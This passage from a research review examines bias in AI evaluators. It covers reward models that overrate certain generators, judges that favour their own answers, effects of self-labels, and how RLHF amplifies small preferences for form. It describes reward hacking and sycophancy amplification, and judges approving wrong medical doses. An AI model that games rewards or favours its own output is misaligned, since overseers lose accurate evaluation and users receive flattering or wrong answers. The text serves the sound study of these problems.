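Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with further preference training, stood out among the generators. Its mismatch against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.162 to 0.639, depending on the reward model. The denominator is never below 0.5, so a mismatch of 0.639 means the two win rates differed by at least 32 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues call this "model preference bias", which could suggest that the reward models recognise Gemma's text. But they also point out that the overrated generators had all gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs. This training may have given the generators traits that reward models score highly. If so, a reward model would overrate any text with those traits, whoever wrote it.

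Another of their results supports this second explanation. They lowered Gemma's scores until its win rate matched the Arena's, relabelled the training pairs accordingly and trained each reward model further. The reward model with the largest mismatch, an older one from Skywork, improved from 68.7 to 73.9 per cent on RM-Bench's chat questions. Further training with the original labels raised it only to 68.9 per cent. GPT-4o wrote both answers to those questions, so learning to score text lower just because Gemma wrote it would not have helped. The new labels had apparently changed how the reward model scored some trait that Gemma shares with GPT-4o.

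Part of the mismatch may not be due to reward model error, because Arena voters have their own preferences about form and their prompts differ from AlpacaEval's.

### Correlating reward with a model's likelihood

Fein and colleagues used a measure that doesn't require knowing who wrote a response. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Text in a model's own manner should be likelier under that model than under others. For model m, prompt x and response y, the average log-likelihood per byte is:

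s_m(y | x) = (1 / bytes(y)) × Σ log P_m(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Commonplace text is likely under every model, so they subtract the median of the same quantity over a panel of other models:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

Suppose a response scores −0.50 under Model M and −0.60, −0.65 and −0.70 under a panel of three other models. The panel's median is −0.65, so Δs is +0.15, and the response is more typical of M than of the panel. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

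The researchers calculated Δs for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses from 24 generators. They then computed the rank correlation between Δs and the scores from each of the five reward models they had tested for length and hedging. A positive correlation means responses more typical of the model tend to get higher rewards.

| Reward model | Average size over ten models | Qwen2.5-7B | The reward model's own base | Lowest of the ten |
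|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | Not in the panel | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

The average correlation is about 0.1 in size, and every reward model has at least one between about 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring a correlation roughly estimates the share of variation in reward ranks it accounts for, which is about 1 per cent for a typical model and 14 per cent for the largest correlation, 0.37.

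The pattern doesn't seem to come from reward models favouring related models. All five had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B, including the two built on Llama 3.1. The two built on Qwen3 had correlations near zero with their own base models. However, Fein and colleagues cite an analysis in *RewardBench 2* which found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average, so a small effect of this kind may exist elsewhere.

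Quality could explain some of the correlations. Three of the four newer reward models gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, an old model, and the fourth's scores had correlations near zero with how typical the text was of Llama 2. If capable models assign relatively high probability to good answers, a reward model that scored only quality would show a similar pattern. But quality is unlikely to explain all of the correlations, because text typical of Gemma 3 12B, a newer and larger model than Qwen2.5-7B, received no extra reward.

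The correlations may also reflect differences between prompts. Fein and colleagues pooled responses to 2,400 prompts, but training a reward model determines only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gave higher scores to all answers about programming, and programming text was especially predictable to Qwen2.5-7B, reward and predictability would correlate even if style had no effect on how the reward model scored responses to the same prompt. Each prompt came with two responses, so correlating the difference in reward with the difference in Δs would remove this problem.

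Ordinary form is harder to rule out. A numbered list may be more likely under Qwen2.5-7B than under the panel, and a reward model that gives numbered lists higher scores will then seem to reward text for resembling Qwen's. Δs measures how closely a text resembles a model's style, which consists largely of form that other models also use.

### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model may also favour a family of generators because it was built from a model in that family. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

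The researchers used word lists from psychology to compare words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than reward models built on Gemma did. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers for a Gemma-based reward model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based one, they included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

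The base models had these leanings before any reward training. Llama ranked agency words higher by probability than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from the other two after that much training.

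This is a preference for certain content, and it doesn't require the reward model to identify the author. "Love" gets the same score in answer to a given question whether Gemma, Llama or a person wrote it, and a single word gives hardly any clue to its author. Yet an inherited preference for content could look like a preference for an author. If Gemma writes more about friendship than Llama does, a Gemma-based reward model may score Gemma's responses higher because of their subject. Scoring text by its author would require the reward model to treat a harmless habit as a sign of the source and score it according to how that source had performed in training.

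The effect of inherited preferences on longer responses is less clear. Christian and colleagues tested only single words, though they cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. Ordinary responses also contain many other features that could outweigh a preference for "freedom" over "love". The related question of whether AI judges favour their own output doesn't apply to reward models, because they don't write responses.

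### The missing experiment

A reward model could produce every result above without having learned to recognise any generator. It might reward accuracy, a tidy layout or talk of friendship, and some generators produce more of these than others. If the same wording earned different scores depending on how the generator that usually produces it fared in training, that would be evidence that the reward model responds to provenance itself.

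A cheap first check is to compare accuracy on pairs by two generators with accuracy on pairs by one, much as stylometrists compare people in the same conversation. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did worse when one generator had written both responses, especially on pairs seen in training. But two responses by one model are also likely to be closer in quality, which makes the choice harder for any evaluator. A better experiment would hold content fixed and control the training data:

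1. Choose questions with checkable answers. For each, write one list of claims that answers it correctly and another that contains an error.
2. Have several generators, including Model M, turn each list into prose of a set length and layout. Check that they have neither added nor dropped a claim, and keep these texts for testing.
3. Train two reward models from the same base model on other responses by these generators. Select the pairs so that M wins 80 per cent of its comparisons in one training set and 20 per cent in the other, while correctness, length and layout predict the winner equally well in both.
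4. Train a third reward model without any of M's responses, and leave at least one other generator out of all three training sets.
5. Score the test texts with all three reward models.

Suppose that M's versions score 0.9 points higher than the other generators' versions of the same claims under the first reward model, and 0.3 points higher under the second. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.9 removes any preference for M's prose that both reward models inherited from their base model, and the remaining 0.6 points come from M's record in training. The third reward model shows how much M's wording adds to the score when M has no record in training.

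Comparing M's answers with those of the generator left out of all three training sets would show how provenance affects the reward model's judgments in practice. If the first reward model often prefers M's wrong answers to the other generator's correct ones, but seldom prefers that generator's wrong answers to M's correct ones, it is putting provenance ahead of content. Repeating the experiment with a different generator in M's place would show whether the result is specific to M's prose.

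Even a clear difference could reflect a preference for a phrase rather than recognition of M. The first reward model might have learned only that "Let's unpack this" goes with winning. Suppose that M also likes to end its answers with "Does that help?" To test for recognition, the researchers could delete this ending from every training response and then add it to test answers that contain none of M's other habits. If the ending raises the score under the reward model trained on M's wins and lowers it under the one trained on M's losses, neither can have learned this from seeing the ending in training. The most likely explanation would be that the base model already associated the two phrases with the same author.

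An auditor who has only a finished reward model can still have several generators phrase the same claims and compare the scores. This would show whether M's wording scores higher than other models' wording, but not whether M's record is the reason.

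## Whether AI judges favour their own writing

An AI judge is a language model, so it can write answers as well as score them, and it sometimes has to score its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output above what its quality warrants. Suppose that Model M compares its own answer to the jacket question with Model N's and prefers its own. At least four things could explain this:

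- M's answer is better.
- The text is familiar. M finds it easy to predict because M tends to write that way.
- M recognises the answer as its own and favours it for that reason.
- A label in the prompt tells M that the answer is its own.

The first explanation involves no bias. Familiarity would also lead M to favour another model's answer that read like its own, while recognition would not. Labelling an answer as M's could affect M's judgement even if the label were false.

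### Two explanations from 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argue in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that recognition leads AI judges to favour their own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and which it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5 per cent of the time, and the models tended to prefer their own work. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90 per cent. A model's preference for its own summaries increased almost linearly with its ability to recognise them.

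Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. They compared eight judges with human voters on Chatbot Arena conversations, using this measure:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 per cent of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5 per cent of the pairs where they preferred the other model's. Its bias score, the difference between these rates, was 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Three judges had negative scores.

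Noise in the human votes could produce much of GPT-4's gap. If GPT-4's answer were better in 95 per cent of pairs, and people picked the worse answer 10 per cent of the time, GPT-4's answer would be the better one in about two-thirds of the pairs where people voted for its opponent. A perfect judge would pick GPT-4's answer in those pairs and get a bias of 0.67.

Wataoka and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four treated their own answers and other models' answers about the same, as would be expected if they favoured familiar text rather than recognised their own. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but its perplexities were not available, so the evidence about the cause does not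 include it.

### From recognition to preference

The recognition account depends on three premises:

1. A judge can tell its own text from other text.
2. Recognising a text as its own makes the judge score it higher.
3. The increase is more than the text's quality warrants.
4. Therefore, a judge gives its own text unearned credit because the text is its own.

Premise 1 is doubtful for a text seen alone. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models a text and asked which of the ten had written it. The models were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7 per cent of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with these families. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves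 as the author.

Choosing between two texts is easier, which may explain why GPT-4 did better in the earlier study. The *READER* classifier showed that text contains clues to its source, but it had learned from labelled examples. A judge might also respond to such clues without being able to report them.

Premise 2 requires that models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. According to a summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to identify their own answer chose the one that seemed best. If so, recognition scores would correlate with preference scores because both measured preference.

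Panickssery and colleagues found that training had not improved the models' own summaries, so better writing could not explain the stronger preference. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. But in all of these tasks the model saw two summaries and answered "1" or "2". A model trained to answer with the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which summary is better. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference, but not as full validation of that claim.

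They did not control for the quality of the summaries either, so premise 3 was left to later work.

### A baseline for judges that are unsure

One way to control for quality is to use questions with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measures how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right. On one task, the averages for 11 judges ranged from 40 to 68 per cent. A judge choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so these rates are not as high as they may seem.

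Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this is uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong is often a poor judge of other answers to it. Their evaluator quality baseline therefore measures how often the judge votes for someone else's wrong answer to the same question:

excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer over a right one) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer over the same right one)

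Suppose model M answered £96 to the jacket question and model N answered £100. When M judges the two answers, it gives its own a 50 per cent chance of being better. A third model also answered £96, and M gives that answer a 45 per cent chance of being better than N's. So at most five percentage points could come from the answer being M's own.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including the one with news summaries. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, it removed 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was unevenly spread. In the table, an answer to an open-ended task counts as wrong if a separate judge rated it the worse of the two.

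| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answers | Excess over other models' wrong answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43.2% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |

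GPT-4, whose preference for its own summaries helped to start this research, voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for its own. Seven of the 11 judges kept a significant self-preference on the exam questions, though, and larger models tended to keep more of it. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier measurements often attributed it to the wrong models.

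The baseline assumes that the two wrong answers are equally plausible, but one could be a small slip in a convincing argument and the other obvious nonsense. When the researchers kept only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer, the results were consistent but less precise. If the other model is related to the judge, its text may also be familiar to the judge, and the subtraction would then remove part of the effect of familiarity along with the effect of uncertainty. The baseline also covers only answers that lost, so it can't show how a judge chooses between two good answers.

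### Choosing sentences instead of writing them

Even with the baseline, a judge's own text still differs in wording from other text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed this difference by having the judges score selections of ready-made sentences. Ten models each received the same pool of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles, and chose the 20 most useful for building a story. Each model did this 30 times, for 300 selections in total. The models didn't write any stories, so none of their phrasing appeared in the material.

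A simple classifier that compared each selection with its five nearest neighbours still identified the right model 50.7 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. The content therefore carried information about provenance, even without the usual clues in the form.

All ten models then scored every selection three times without being told which model had made it. They used seven-point scales for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Two judges, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Qwen model, scored their own selections significantly lower.

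To separate self-preference from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β_S × (1 if the selection is the judge's own) + judge + selector + selection

The judge term accounts for some judges being stricter than others, the selector term for some models choosing better than others, and the selection term for repeated scores of the same item. The coefficient β_S measures self-preference after these adjustments. With all ten judges, it was +0.181 points. But in every category, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 had each given at least 81 per cent of their scores to two adjacent values, so they barely distinguished between selections. Without them, β_S was +0.003, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

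Researchers can get the answer they want by dropping judges after seeing their scores. Chae and colleagues therefore also refitted the model with all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. The average effect was again not significant, but it varied a good deal between judges, so some may favour their own selections while others mark them down.

The result is evidence against the idea that a judge automatically favours work it recognises as its own, unless the clues were too weak for the judge to use. Chae and colleagues argue that it is also evidence against familiarity as the explanation, because a judge should find its own selection the most familiar. But the experiment is a weak test of familiarity if, as seems likely, a model's choice of a sentence is a poor guide to how predictable it finds the wording.

 

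### What a label does

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they paired 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored about equally when they were unlabelled. Each selection then appeared once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

| Who really made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
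|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. The difference between the columns is strong evidence of a label effect because both columns contain the same selections. The similarity between the rows is not further evidence against blind self-preference, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own blind scores.

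Six judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when the judge scored them blind, and lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so it does not simply make a judge more generous.

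The effect can be much smaller in other tests. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) attached similar labels to proposed answers. Averaged over 40 model versions, answers scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled as the model's own than when labelled as another model's. When asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 versions in the matched comparison corrected every answer under either label. These errors may have been too easy to reveal a difference, but the result shows that a label can change a model's ratings without changing whether it corrects an error.

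When labels name a model, its reputation also affects the judgement. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that Gemini preferred its own text 45.3 per cent of the time without labels and 11.32 per cent of the time when labels correctly named each text's author. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by naming no models.

### Effects that survive their controls

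Two other studies from 2026 found a clear self-preference without any labels. Both compare different judges on the same answer, so a judge does not look biased just because its own answer is good.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The main measure is:

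rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and its author places it third, the rank bias is 1. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94. It placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others placed them at about 4.7.

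Simpler measures would have led to different conclusions. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its rank bias was only 0.97. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above just 30.2 per cent of competitors and might have seemed not to favour itself, yet its rank bias was 0.73. Compared with other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marked all answers strictly.

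Removing the scoring criteria left the bias at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. On another 200 questions, naming the author of every answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. In simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference, in which a judge favours models from its own family. It used four open families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and no judge scored its own text. How much more often a judge picked its own family than the others correlated almost perfectly with the quality of each family's answers (r = 0.95). By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4).

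A judge's support for a family has two parts: the family's general strength, b, and the extra support from that particular judge, γ. With four families, comparing candidates under one judge gives 4/3 × (b + γ). Comparing judges on one candidate family gives 4/3 × γ, because the family's strength cancels. By this second measure, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points. All four families had a positive bias, with an average of 6.7 points. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of the items.

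Familiarity statistically accounts for much of judges' preference for text from their own family. Such text was about twice as predictable to a judge, token for token, as text from other families. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues caution against reading this as the share of the preference that predictability causes, because something else could make a text both easy to predict and appealing to the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that response style and the data used in a judge's later training also influence self-preference.

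Holding the answer fixed does not rule out that a model writes and judges by the same standards. A model that has learned to put the dose first in a medical answer may rank such answers highly, whoever wrote them. If it has learned a wrong dose, it may write that dose and later mark it correct. Both can happen without the model recognising its own writing or finding the wording familiar. Marking a wrong dose correct would be a serious error, and the doctors' review that could detect it was not complete when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

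*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two separate judges had scored as nearly equal. Of the 20 models tested as judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. However, the baseline was the same judge's choices between other models' answers, not other judges' views of the same answer, so a model whose style every judge liked could appear to favour itself.

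Judges can also be biased against writing from models like themselves when the answer is held fixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge chose its own family's feedback 2.78 points less often than other judges did. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that two of six judges marked down answers from models that generate text the same way they do.

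### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the judges saw | Comparison | Result without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Wrong or inferior answers | Same judge, another model's wrong answer | About a tenth of the apparent bias remained |
| Chae and colleagues | Selections of ready-made sentences | Own and other selections, adjusted for judge and selector | No average bias |
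| Ansari and colleagues | Full medical answers | Same answer, other judges | 1.22 places out of eight |
| Awuni and colleagues | Full answers to open-ended prompts | Same family's answers, other families' judges | 6.7 points |

Chae and Ansari most likely disagree because their tasks differ. Each compares its judges on the same material, and both include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which showed no significant preference for its own sentence selections but ranked its own medical answers 0.68 places too high. The medical answers contained each model's wording, layout, choice of evidence and factual beliefs, while the selections reflected only its preferences in story elements. If self-preference depends on any of the properties missing from the selections, it would appear only in the medical study.

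The metric probably adds to the gap. A judge that ranks answers has to separate even those it would score almost equally, and the middle five of the eight medical models were close in quality. A slight preference for its own answer could therefore move that answer several places. On Chae's seven-point scale, the same preference might not change the score. But ranking can't explain the whole gap, because Ansari and colleagues also found a positive effect in the consultations after putting each judge's marks on a common scale.

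Roytburg and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether a judge prefers its own mistakes to other models' mistakes, looking only at answers that lost, where uncertainty is greatest. If two models share a mistaken belief, the judge may approve both wrong answers, and their baseline will subtract the effect. In the medical study, the effect of the same belief would count as self-preference if most of the other judges did not share it, so the two results can both be right.

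The label results conflict less than they seem to. The label "your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, but a model's name does so only if the judge knows its own name. Bai and colleagues quote GPT-5 reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released yet. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they thought they were at the time. Labelling the medical answers with their authors' names may therefore have introduced an effect of reputation without reliably showing each judge which answer was its own.

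To separate the remaining explanations for the medical result, an outside model could rephrase all eight answers to each question in one style, keeping every claim, and the same judges could rank them again. If the bias disappeared, the cause would be wording or layout that a judge finds familiar or recognises as its own. If the bias remained, the more likely cause would be standards or mistakes that the judge shares with the author, and doctors could check whether the claims that only the author's own judge approved were true.

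## When a preference for form makes the reward wrong

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a reward measures and what its designers want. It can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the mismatch without getting better at its task. An evaluator that gives extra points for a form may be misspecified, but it may also be right, since designers often want that form as well as good content.

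### Sensitivity to form and error about form

T_r is the treatment effect of a form on the evaluator's score, and T_R is the form's effect on the true reward, in the same units. The evaluator is sensitive to the form if T_r is not zero, and misjudges it if T_r differs from T_R. Either condition can hold without the other.

Suppose a user asks for a command to paste into a terminal. One response puts the command in a code block, and another puts the same command at the end of a sentence, where the user may copy the full stop as well. The code block makes the response more useful, so an evaluator that scored the two equally would be wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues found something similar with lists, which both people and reward models liked. After they trained reward models to disfavour lists, the models disagreed with people on 17.3 per cent of pairs, up from 12.6 per cent.

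Suppose an evaluator strips the layout from every answer to the jacket question, then gives a point to any answer that states a price and shows a calculation. Polished and plain versions of an answer would always get the same score, but answers of £96 and £100 would also score the same. Training on this reward would therefore not make a policy more accurate. The retrained reward model in *Patterning in Practice* had a milder form of this problem.

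Sensitivity to form is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reward model to be misspecified, and an auditor also has to judge how much form should matter in the task.

### Three causes of the same bonus

Suppose an audit finds that a reward model adds 0.2 points for bold type in answers to factual questions, where its designers think bold type adds nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model will prefer the bold version of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time. At least three causes could produce this bonus:

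- Rater taste: the raters preferred bold answers to equally good plain ones, and the reward model learned this correctly.
- Confounded data: the raters judged only quality, but the bold answers in the training pairs were usually better, so bold type helped to predict the raters' choices.
- Poor generalisation: the raters judged well and the data contained plenty of good plain answers and bad bold ones, but the reward model learned the wrong rule. It might have learned that bold type helps in how-to guides and extended the bonus to factual questions.

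More data of the same kind will not correct rater taste or confounding, because the new labels would contain the same pattern.

### What human raters reward

Research up to 2024 found that people reward more than accuracy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites Hosking and colleagues, who found that people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were, and Sharma and colleagues, who found that people preferred responses that agreed with them. The models in those studies are now outdated, but later work has found related preferences.

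Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, a dataset in which participants rated responses to their own prompts from 1 to 100 in late 2023. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which model had written each one. A response one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points on average, and one with a standard deviation more lists and headings received 1.93 more. But the median response had only 57 words, so a longer one could easily have included more useful content. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, which suggests that some treated length as a sign of information. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, as we would expect if they were rating what they wanted.

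*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fitted a model of users' choices to 115,396 Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. For a user with average tastes, a response one standard deviation longer beat an otherwise similar one 60 per cent of the time. A response with a perfect accuracy score beat one that scored 7 only 57 per cent of the time, while a 7 beat a 3 73 per cent of the time. Extra length could therefore make up for a small error but not a large one. The accuracy score does not measure completeness, so voters may partly have been rewarding fuller answers.

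Users also differed. A response with a table won 54 per cent of the time for the average user, but Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42 per cent of users preferred the response without it. A reward model that learned the average taste would give tables a small bonus, which would be wrong for about two users in five.

Neither study held content fixed. Juzek and Ward (2025) came closer in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They listed the words that a Llama model used more often after training partly on human preferences. Raters then compared 30 pairs of scientific abstracts of matched length and chose the one with many more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time. The abstracts in each pair came from the same keywords but were not paraphrases, so their content may still have differed a little.

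Whether a preference for form is an error depends on what the designers want. Juzek and Ward note that the people who supply preference data may like words that other users find irritating. The conflict can be more serious in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses in clinical comparisons were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. A developer who wanted safe medical advice would be wrong to train on those preferences alone.

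### Telling the causes apart

An auditor can start by asking raters from the original pool, with the original instructions, to compare bold and plain versions that make the same claims. If they choose the bold version 52.5 per cent of the time, that is a lead of 0.1 points under the Bradley–Terry formula, so rater taste would account for half of the 0.2-point bonus.

To explain the other half, the auditor needs training pairs in which bold type and quality vary independently and the labels depend only on quality. Questions with checkable answers are the easiest source of such pairs. The auditor then trains a new reward model on these pairs and measures the bonus again on new prompts.

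| Cause | Raters comparing equal answers | Bonus after training on the independent pairs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater taste | Prefer bold type | Disappears | Change the raters, their instructions or what they see, then relabel |
| Confounded data | Indifferent | Disappears | Add good plain answers and bad bold ones |
| Poor generalisation | Indifferent | Remains | Change the base model or the training method, or add pairs from the prompts where the rule fails |

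The retraining test cannot show whether rater taste or confounded data caused the bonus, because the new pairs remove both. The auditor therefore also needs the raters' comparisons. If the bonus shrinks without disappearing, it probably has more than one cause.

Rater taste is hard to correct with ordinary quality control. Developers often discard labels on which raters disagree, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, which agreement checks will not remove. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, adds that many such effects are ordinary tendencies of human judgement, not labelling mistakes. A better remedy is to change the task, for example by having raters check each answer's claims before they choose, or by showing them both answers in plain text.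 But if the designers want to know what users like, and the raters resemble those users, the raters' taste may not need correcting.

Clear evidence of poor generalisation is harder to find. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied more on length for unseen pairs. They conclude that the models favoured the longer response by default and had to memorise the pairs in which a shorter one had won. They call this overgeneralisation. But one of their two datasets was PRISM, where Chen and colleagues found that raters gave longer responses higher ratings. A reward model that had learned the raters' average taste perfectly would also do badly on unseen exceptions to it. Training on PRISM prompts with labels from an answer key would help to show how much of the reliance on length came from the reward model rather than the raters.

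### How training enlarges a small preference

A bonus that changes an evaluator's choice in only a few pairs can change a policy much more. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression is:

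π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of original probability times exp(r/β) over all responses to the prompt, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the starting policy's responses use bold type, that all responses are otherwise equal, and that the reward model adds 0.2 points for bold type. With β = 0.1, each bold response gets a weight of exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 7.39, and each plain one gets a weight of 1. The new share of bold responses is:

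(0.1 × 7.39) / (0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.739 / 1.639 ≈ 45%

The evaluator preferred bold type in only 55 per cent of pairs, but training raised the share of responses that use it from 10 to 45 per cent. The size of this increase depends heavily on β.

| β | Weight of a bold response | Share of responses with bold type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 86% |

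Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so it would raise the share from 45 to 86 per cent without changing which response the reward model prefers in any pair. As Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models that rank every pair identically can produce different policies, so benchmark accuracy cannot show how common a form will become.

A large reward for correctness does not prevent the increase in bold type. If correct answers are no more likely than wrong ones to use bold type, and the two rewards are added together, correct answers will become more common but the share of bold type will still rise to 45 per cent. This happens because the policy can earn the bonus for bold type without becoming less accurate.

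When scores vary within each group, the average bonus can give the wrong direction of change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among responses with the trait than among those without it. Suppose that every plain response scores 0, nine in ten bold responses score −0.1, and the remaining bold ones score 0.5. The bold responses average −0.04, slightly below the plain ones. But with β = 0.1, each high-scoring bold response gets a weight of 148, compared with 1 for a plain response. The share of bold responses therefore rises from 10 to 63 per cent, whereas an auditor who reports only the average effect would predict a fall.

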